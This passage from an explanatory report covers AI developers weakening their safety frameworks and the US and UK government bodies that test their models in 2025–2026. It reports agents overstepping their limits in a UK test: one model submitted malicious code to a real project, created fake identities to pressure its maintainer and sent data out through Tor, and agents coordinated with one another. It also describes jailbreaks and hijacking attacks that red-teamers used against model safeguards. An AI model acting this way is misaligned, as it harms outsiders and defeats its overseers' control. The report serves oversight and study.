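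The rate depends on how finely one divides the text. The strict rate falls to 49 per cent if a whole section counts as announced whenever the company clearly announced one change in it. Longer accounts were not much more complete than short ones. Companies that listed more separate items tended to omit less, but eight pairs are too few to establish this.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments that Zhu counted, 230 (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This share stays between 67 and 78 per cent when any one company is left out. Three revisions contained more strengthening than weakening changes: Meta's in 2026, Google DeepMind's from version 3.0 to 3.1, and a small one by xAI in late 2025.

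The 75 per cent figure excludes the 173 commitments that companies added, a third of them in Meta's revision. If additions are included, weakenings make up about 48 per cent of all material changes. A typical revision therefore loosened old promises and added new ones. These counts don't show whether the loosening or the additions mattered more, because Microsoft's less frequent discussions and the end of Anthropic's promise to pause training each count as one weakening.

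Some of the weakened promises had included numbers that were later removed. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research used to refer to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version kept the acceleration but compared it only with "historical rates", though the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI had required its models to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In June 2026 it replaced this lenient rule with general criteria for acceptable risk. Without a number, a company can more easily argue that its model has not crossed the line.

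### Were companies quieter about the weaker promises?

Under the strict reading, companies were silent about 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. They were silent about a larger share of weakenings than of strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. The exception was Anthropic's first revision, where the company was silent about a larger share of strengthenings.

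This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Under the lenient reading, the figures are 33 and 30 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often, but were less clear about what had changed when they weakened a promise. The result also depends heavily on one revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, in which the company clearly announced eight of ten strengthenings and none of six weakenings. Without that revision, the strict figures are 69 and 59 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 18 points to about 9.

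Zhu also compared revisions before and after 1 January 2026, when a Californian law began requiring large developers to justify material changes. The strict rate was 60 per cent in the three earlier revisions and 67 per cent in the five later ones, while the share of weakenings fell from 78 to 72 per cent. Silent changes therefore remained common after the law took effect, but the two groups are very small and involve different companies, so comparing them can't show what the law did. A company can give a reason for a revision without listing everything it changed, and Zhu proposes that regulators require a full list of changes.

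### How far to trust the numbers

Claude models did the first round of coding. Zhu, who had written the coding rules, then reviewed the disputed cases, and more Claude models checked the results. No other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic makes Claude and also wrote two of the eight revisions with an account, which is another reason to want human coders.

The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less well on whether it was announced or only partly announced. On a sample of 33 changes, two other Claude models chose the same label as Zhu, out of three, about 76 per cent of the time, and agreed with Zhu 94 per cent of the time on whether the company had mentioned the change at all. When Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries, the lenient rate fell from 53 per cent to about 30, and the strict rate from 67 to 64. The strict rate is therefore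 steadier, but it depends on counting a vague mention as no mention.

The study doesn't compare AI developers with companies in other industries. Banks and drug companies also revise long policy documents, and nobody has checked whether their accounts of the changes are any more complete. The study also can't establish why AI developers' accounts are incomplete. A company might want to hide weakened commitments, or the people who write the accounts may be more interested in the new parts they worked on.

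Zhu's study also does not show that competition caused the weakening, because Zhu did not measure how close a company's rivals were when the company revised its framework. Testing the race models' predictions about close contests would require comparing the dates of the revisions with the gaps between the leading AI models. A few changes do refer to rivals directly, including OpenAI's competitor clause, which OpenAI announced openly.

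### Scoring the frameworks against 65 criteria

Zhu measured how frameworks had changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, assessed the quality of the twelve frameworks by scoring them against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

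Companies received a score between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion. A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider". Anthropic came first overall with 34 per cent, OpenAI second with 33, and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best passage any company had written on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could have improved their scores a great deal by adopting the others' best passages.

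The low scores partly reflect a deliberately high standard, since other dangerous industries took decades to develop the practices it requires, but some of the gaps are still striking. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for appointing an executive responsible for risk, and no other company scored above 25. All twelve companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Such a promise matters a good deal if outside testing is to affect a release.

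Two details affect how to read the ranking. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, the United Arab Emirates company that came third with 24 per cent. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, so it does not reflect any changes the company made in 2026.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers much more than frameworks. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including how their models perform on safety tests, how they treat whistleblowers and whether they let outsiders test models before release. Seven reviewers, most of them academics, read evidence gathered up to 3 June. They gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades but didn't publish the individual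 ones, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning their pledges to pause. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both finished above xAI, even though they had published no safety framework and xAI had one.

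The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and this affects the index. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Axios noted that several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share the institute's worries. A panel with other views might well have given every company higher grades, but it would be less likely to reverse the ranking, because the same worries apply to every company.

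Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers decide how to use its models and can add whatever controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection is fair for indicators that reward control over how people use a model, but it does not explain why Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, had still not published a full safety framework. A company that publishes weights can still describe how it tests for danger before release, and that testing matters more because the company cannot take the weights back.

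The Future of Life Institute wants the grades to create "reputational pressure", much as crash ratings did. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and noted that more than half of the nine companies had answered it. That is weak evidence of an effect on safety, and xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not answer this one. Unlike the crash testers, who took their own measurements, the institute relied mainly on public information and had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

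### What the three measures show together

Five companies appear in all three studies. The last column of this table combines the changes Zhu traced for each company, without additions:

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) | Share of changes that weakened a commitment (Zhu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 88% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 94% |
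| Meta | 21% | D+ | 46% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 59% |
| xAI | 16% | F | 65% |

The two companies with the best scores also have the highest shares of weakening. One likely reason is that a company can only weaken a promise it has made, and these two had promised more than most. A high share in the last column therefore does not mean that a company now promises less than its rivals.

The first two columns are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for the part of its index on frameworks. Stelling and colleagues still put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, because Meta's framework was more explicit about how an attack might happen and how the company would monitor released models. The institute, which also considered research, testing and other conduct, put Google DeepMind well ahead.

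### Why weaker wording need not mean weaker safeguards

Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can improve its testing while simplifying what it publishes about it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, for instance, did not lower any protection already in use. In other cases the old promise may have been badly designed. Anthropic used to commit to a full assessment whenever a model had made a large enough jump in ability or six months of improvements had built up, a rule its Risk Reports have since replaced. Zhu counted this as a weakening, but Anthropic could catch as much with regular reports as it did under the old rule, unless models improve quickly between reports.

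A strongly worded commitment doesn't guarantee that a developer will keep it either. xAI had committed to sharing its test results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4 exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. Outsiders could have cited the draft thresholds when asking what xAI had done about Grok 4, but the final framework gave them no standard to measure the model against.

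A weaker framework gives a company more freedom to lower its safeguards later without breaking a promise. To find out whether the company has used that freedom, outsiders need to know which tests it ran, what the results were and what it did in response. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks are limited, with little public information and no standard audits.

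## Government testing bodies under political and commercial pressure, 2025 to 2026

Government testers can examine unreleased models and confidential test results, so they can check far more of a developer's work than outside researchers. But they depend on developers for access, and on politicians for their money, leaders and freedom to publish. In 2026 the American government repeatedly changed who could test a model, who could use it and who could read the results, sometimes against the developers' wishes.

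### New names and narrower aims

Britain was the first to rename its institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the institute to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented this as sharpening the institute's focus rather than changing its purpose, and UK AISI has continued to test whether models misbehave without being instructed to, as well as whether criminals can misuse them.

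The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary tests but also took on the job of defending American companies against foreign rules. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI had been expected to switch from making AI safer to speeding it up. But it continued testing, and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

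A tester that also defends its country's industry can have conflicting aims. If CAISI found a serious flaw in an American model, publishing the finding could help a Chinese competitor and embarrass a company whose interests the centre is meant to protect abroad. This conflict does not necessarily distort CAISI's results, but it gives outsiders a good reason to want to see the results.

### Two directors and three new agreements

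In April 2026 CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, reportedly lost the job after four days. Axios gives no reason for his departure, but he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration over military use of its models, and that may have counted against him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

Under Fall, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. It renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI action plan. All five agreements allow the centre to test models before and after release. Meta was not among the five developers. xAI had never signed the White House commitments of 2023, so its agreement extended the centre's reach.

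The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering compulsory clearance for new models. The timing fits Ball and Frazier's argument that developers cooperate partly to avoid compulsory review, but it is weak evidence because agreements of this kind probably take longer than a day to negotiate. The agreements also did little to inform the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier ones, with OpenAI and Anthropic, did not provide for publishing the tests or their results.

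### The order of 2 June

President Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI in late May because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, then signed a version less than two weeks later, according to Newsday. The earlier draft reportedly gave the government access to new models for 90 days before release. TechTarget reports that the final version cut this to 30 days.

Suppose Halden, the hypothetical developer, is training a model that is unusually good at hacking. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Halden may ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. If the model is covered, Halden may give the government access for up to 30 days, with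 protections for Halden's trade secrets. Halden and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to these partners. Ordinary customers might have to wait longer, though news reports, including Newsday's, often describe the period as the month before public release. Halden can also decline to take part.

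The order covers only some of the risks that safety frameworks cover. It designates models by cyber ability alone, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift in American policy from safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also says the voluntary process could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the government defines "covered" too narrowly, or a review is too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details of every leading model on federal computers would also create a target for spies.

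The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent, NIST, advises on the design of the process but is not among the agencies that the NSA's director must consult when deciding whether a model is covered. The order therefore gave the main decision to an intelligence agency, a month after CAISI extended its agreements to three more developers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers, though using them would take time and money. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice of partners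 affects competition as well as safety, because partners get the most capable models before their competitors do. If the criteria were secret, it would be hard to tell whether the government was favouring particular companies.

### Anthropic withdraws two models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used a compulsory power instead. The Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced public model, and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*, the ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by cutting off every customer.

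Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method got the model to help with cybersecurity tasks, including finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had given it no detailed written explanation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

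By 27 June the US government had allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American companies, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and access to Fable 5 began to return the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department, particularly regarding foreign users.

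CAISI did have a part in this episode. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it wrote that the centre had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this. If it is accurate, one part of the Commerce Department found the old safeguards very strong while another had withdrawn the model because of a way round them. These positions may be compatible, since CAISI may have run its tests only after the ban, and strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw. But the government did not publish the centre's findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether they influenced either the ban or its end.

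### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of customers vetted by the government. Axios attributes this to a government request, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) refers to pressure. OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

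Anthropic also objected, though it accepted the case for some government control. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), it asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Stratfor warned that restrictions like these could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. While Anthropic's best models were unavailable, its American rivals could also continue selling theirs. Unlike the common rule in Gan's model, an order aimed at one company disadvantages it without restraining the others.

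### The argument over licensing

The Foundation for American Innovation argued in *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) that the executive order had established compulsory licensing in practice, and cited the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress, on the political left, later reached the same conclusion.

Lutnick's words support them. When Fable 5 returned, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. Companies may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary review by a government that buys their products. TechTarget suggests that taking part may be an unofficial requirement for those with federal contracts.

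The commentary in Just Security, however, points out that the order uses the word "voluntary" in both of its main provisions on AI companies and cites no statute that would let the government compel them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reads the order as rejecting an "FDA for AI", meaning an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But the center adds that the government's new tests could one day support a compulsory system, which would need a way to measure when a model had become dangerous.

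The dates also count against blaming the order. The government had not finished the voluntary framework in June, so it cannot have used that framework against either company. It restricted Anthropic under export-control powers that existed already, and GPT-5.6 through a request. The three measures differ in other ways too:

| | Executive order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the company lawfully refuse? | Yes | No | No legal order reported |
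| When did it apply? | Before release | After release | At release |
| Which companies did it cover? | Any developer that chose to take part | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Did the government publish its criteria? | No, the tests are classified | No | No |

Developers therefore did not legally need a licence. But the government had restricted the newest models of two leading developers within a fortnight, so any company planning a launch had good reason to seek the government's agreement first. The ban on foreign users was especially powerful because Anthropic could not apply it without shutting out Americans too. Ball and Frazier doubt that a president can order companies to submit models for vetting, but the Fable case shows that the government could stop the sale of a finished model without that power.

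A proper licensing system might have been easier for companies to tolerate, because it would normally have published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so hadn't prepared or hired the necessary experts. Axios' *AI+ Government* similarly described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

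The possibility of a ban could change how much developers show voluntary testers such as CAISI. A company might show less if it feared that a bad result would take its product off the market, or more so that officials did not first hear of a problem from someone else. The Fable case supports showing more, since the damaging finding came from Amazon, and Anthropic could not have prevented it by keeping CAISI out.

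### The framework that the government kept secret

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that they had met the deadline, according to a White House official, and were discussing the next steps. But CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House was still keeping the framework secret.

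The day before, 28 organisations had written to the president asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was signed by groups ranging from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to the Center for American Progress. The groups accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for national security. Their main complaint was that people could not hold the government to rules they had not seen. They also worried that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage and give the large ones too much influence over the rules. They added that Congress was trying to write a law on the same subject without knowing how the existing process worked.

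The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office was still refusing in early November.

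Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable. A developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them, much as Volkswagen exploited the published emissions test, and a published set of hacking tasks might help criminals. But neither reason applies to how many days the government gets, which agencies see a model, or what happens if it fails. Unless those terms are published, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer or the government has broken its word, just as they could not after Bletchley Park.

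### Washington asks to test first

In September the American government also restricted British testing. On 9 September Kelly (2026) reported, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that UK AISI had been left out of the early tests of an Anthropic model for the first time. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners.

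On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) interprets the request as covering the models launched that week. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

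A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a sensible reason for a short delay, because a model that can find software flaws is useful to whoever gets it first. The official also said the United States had followed this policy for every new frontier model. That is harder to accept, because UK AISI had usually tested models before release and Anthropic had never left it out before that month. Either the policy was new, or American agencies had previously applied it in a way that left UK AISI enough time to test before release.

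### Whether British access has resumed

American officials reversed the request in October. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, developers could again give UK AISI new models before release without offending the administration. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, adds that Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied privately for this. The restored access also covered Google DeepMind, although it is based in London.

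UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, includes tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. Testing before release has therefore resumed for at least one Anthropic model. This is better evidence of sharing than permission alone, which does not prove that companies shared their models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between Politico's report and the reversal on 11 October. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so UK AISI went at least a month without assured early access to the company's newest models. Developers released several important models in that time.

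### Separating developers' choices from governments'

UK AISI had gone without early access before, but for different reasons:

| Episode | Who kept the testers out | Main reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, early 2024 | The developers | Practical difficulty, fear of delay and leaks; Meta also cited its home country's rules |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google DeepMind, which shared it only after launch | The company called the release experimental |
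| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic, while coordinating with the White House | American organisations first |
| New OpenAI and Anthropic models, late September 2026 | The White House, by request | American testing first |

Commercial competition explains the 2024 gaps in access much better than the 2026 ones. In 2024 no government was blocking access, so the developers could have given it to UK AISI whenever they chose. In 2026 access returned after the White House dropped its request, which suggests that the companies had been willing to share their models all along.

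The companies still had some choice in September 2026, since the White House had made a request and the reports mention no law requiring them to comply. But Anthropic had lost the use of two models for more than two weeks that summer because of the same government, and OpenAI had limited a launch to please it. Neither company had much to gain by refusing. A British tester with no legal right to see a model could do little to protect them from the US government.

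"Rivalry" is also a strong word for what happened between two allies, since the Americans wanted to go first and relented within weeks. The two governments did disagree about regulation. At the United Nations, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just promised to use his country's G20 presidency to seek common safety standards, while President Trump wanted developers largely to police themselves. Butcher expected that disagreement to continue after access was restored. Whatever one calls the episode, the practical danger for UK AISI was that a foreign government could end its access with a request and restore it by changing its mind.

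British ministers could respond by passing a law to compel access, but this could force an American developer to disobey either the British or the American government. The developer might then delay selling the model in Britain, the outcome Reynolds feared when he rejected compulsory testing.

### CAISI's money, leaders and silence

In November the Associated Press published the fullest public account of CAISI's condition, carried by ABC News. The centre, by then officially called CAISSI, received $10 million a year. That was about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies that UK AISI had roughly $80 million, although Britain has a much smaller AI industry. Split evenly among the five developers with testing agreements in May, the American budget would come to $2 million each, with nothing left for work on foreign models or standards.

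CAISSI had also lost staff and had no permanent head, so the director of NIST, its parent institute, was running it too. The centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI stood to benefit, because a well-funded centre with settled methods would be easier to plan around than the interventions of June.

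Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials might alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan experts.

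Others made the serious argument that the arrangement could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The June order had left CAISI out of the main decision on new models, and a small office inside NIST has little influence over a dispute between the Commerce Department and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Testers who can speak directly to the White House may get a dangerous finding acted on before a launch. Closeness to power has also helped in Britain, where UK AISI needed a minister's lobbying to regain access.

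UK AISI also belongs to a government department and answers to ministers, so political control cannot be the main difference between the two bodies. The British institute has a larger budget and its own director, and it publishes regularly. Public reports make interference easier to detect because outsiders can compare a minister's statement with the testers' findings. CAISI's staff had informal instructions and published no findings, so an official could have softened a result without leaving a public trace, though no one has shown that this happened. More money would help the centre run better tests but would not by itself answer the critics.

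### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, which also explains CAISSI's latest name. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president, speaking at the White House that day, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

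The accord's signatories differ from the companies that had agreed to let CAISI test their models. Microsoft had a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five companies with testing agreements in May. A company could therefore promise outside audits without agreeing to let the government test its models.

A presidential task force is in charge of carrying out the accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and that it adopted its charter a week later. A reporting requirement is hard to reconcile with a voluntary accord, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The task force also seemed not to include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to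 which the June order had given several jobs. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who thought the agency's absence could hamper the task force's work with power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure.

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates for four central goals of what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls a "nonbinding accord". The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give the timetable:

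| What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Form internal safety teams | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire outside auditors | 31 December 2026 |
| Set minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Arrange reviews by company boards | January 2027 |

These dates improve on the White House commitments of 2023, which had no deadlines. The Seoul deadline suggested that a date can get companies to act even without a penalty.

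The order of the dates is less promising, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they must set the standards that the auditors might check. Early hiring could be useful if the auditors help write demanding standards, but the companies are hiring the auditors and may also have the main say over what counts as adequate. Like the auditors in Responsible Care, an AI auditor could confirm that a company has procedures, a safety team and board meetings in place, and still have no grounds to object to the release of a dangerous model.

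## What outside tests have changed at AI developers

Some public evidence shows what developers changed after UK AISI and CAISI tested their models, but the developers wrote most of it.

### From a repaired flaw to a cancelled release

| Effect of a test | Cost to the developer | Public cases after a UK AISI or CAISI finding |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw fixed | Often only hours or days of engineering | Several, at OpenAI and Anthropic |
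| Safeguards strengthened | Weeks of work, and sometimes stricter filters that annoy customers | At least two, at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| A release delayed | Lost sales, and perhaps a lost lead | None known |
| A release cancelled | Much of the money spent on the model | None known |

Competition gives a company little reason to skip a repair that takes a day, because the company loses no ground to its rivals by making it. Delays and cancellations are much better evidence that testing can influence a developer even when acting on the results sets it back.

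A change that follows a test might have happened anyway. Halden, the hypothetical developer, repaired its biology filter after the British testers got round it, but its own engineers might have found the same hole a week later. Crediting the testers requires some reason to think the company would otherwise have missed the problem or left it unfixed.

### The fixes of 2025

In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web, in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by retraining its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous material. The two teams met about once a week.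 UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated methods to get through, and developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded.

At least some of this happened before release, since the testers were working on prototypes, but OpenAI does not say how many of the reports arrived before either launch. OpenAI would probably have found some of the flaws anyway, because its other testing of the biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours. But UK AISI, unlike an ordinary attacker, could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, switch off individual protections and keep going when the company would have banned anyone else. Because few other people could have found the flaws, it is more likely that the institute caused the fixes but less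 likely that the fixes stopped a real attack.

CAISI made its best-documented finding, two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, after the product was released, though early access had helped its staff understand it. An attacker could have used the flaws to control the computer systems that the agent was using and to impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Someone else might have found it eventually, but the attack required expertise in both conventional hacking and AI, so CAISI's work probably led to an earlier fix.

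Both bodies also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the company released models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several ways the testers disguised dangerous requests or misled the classifiers. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but one attack worked on so many kinds of request that the company restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. This is the most convincing case from 2025, because a specific finding led to a large and specific change. Anthropic also pays members of the public who report flaws, and one of them might have found the same attack. However, the company thinks expert teams are better at finding complex attacks. It says the testers found vulnerabilities both before and after release, but not which were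 found when.

The testing bodies published little evidence of their own about these fixes. NIST credited CAISI's work with concrete security improvements at both companies, and UK AISI described helping developers strengthen their systems, but both referred readers to the companies' posts. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* also attributed the findings to the companies' statements. The accounts agree partly because they share sources. Neither company's post mentions a delayed or cancelled release.

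### The UK AISI test of July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a routine test of how well AI agents could hack into a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. It gave seven models 122 attempts in total. To measure what the models could do at their best, the institute left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

On 28 July UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It had also created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

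UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The institute found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases this was only because individual people had been vigilant.

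UK AISI accepted part of the blame. Nobody was watching the runs live, and the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. This mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in some runs with the right instructions.

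The clearest changes after the incident were at UK AISI itself, which said that its staff would have to justify giving a model internet access, and that it would monitor tests as they ran and check that agents could solve each challenge as intended. The changes at the developers mostly concerned how to run such tests. OpenAI, which heard about the incident from UK AISI on 3 August, promised clearer procedures for stopping tests and reporting incidents. Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic also tightened its containment and monitoring and paused some outside cyber tests.

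Anthropic would probably have tightened its procedures even without UK AISI's test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had disclosed three other break-ins by its models on 30 July, five days before UK AISI published its report. A mistake in another organisation's test environment caused those break-ins, and Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR wide access to its staff and records to investigate them. UK AISI's test added detailed evidence of a model deceiving real people to finish a task. Mythos 5 was already in use by then, so the finding came too late to affect its first release.

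### What the October investigation found

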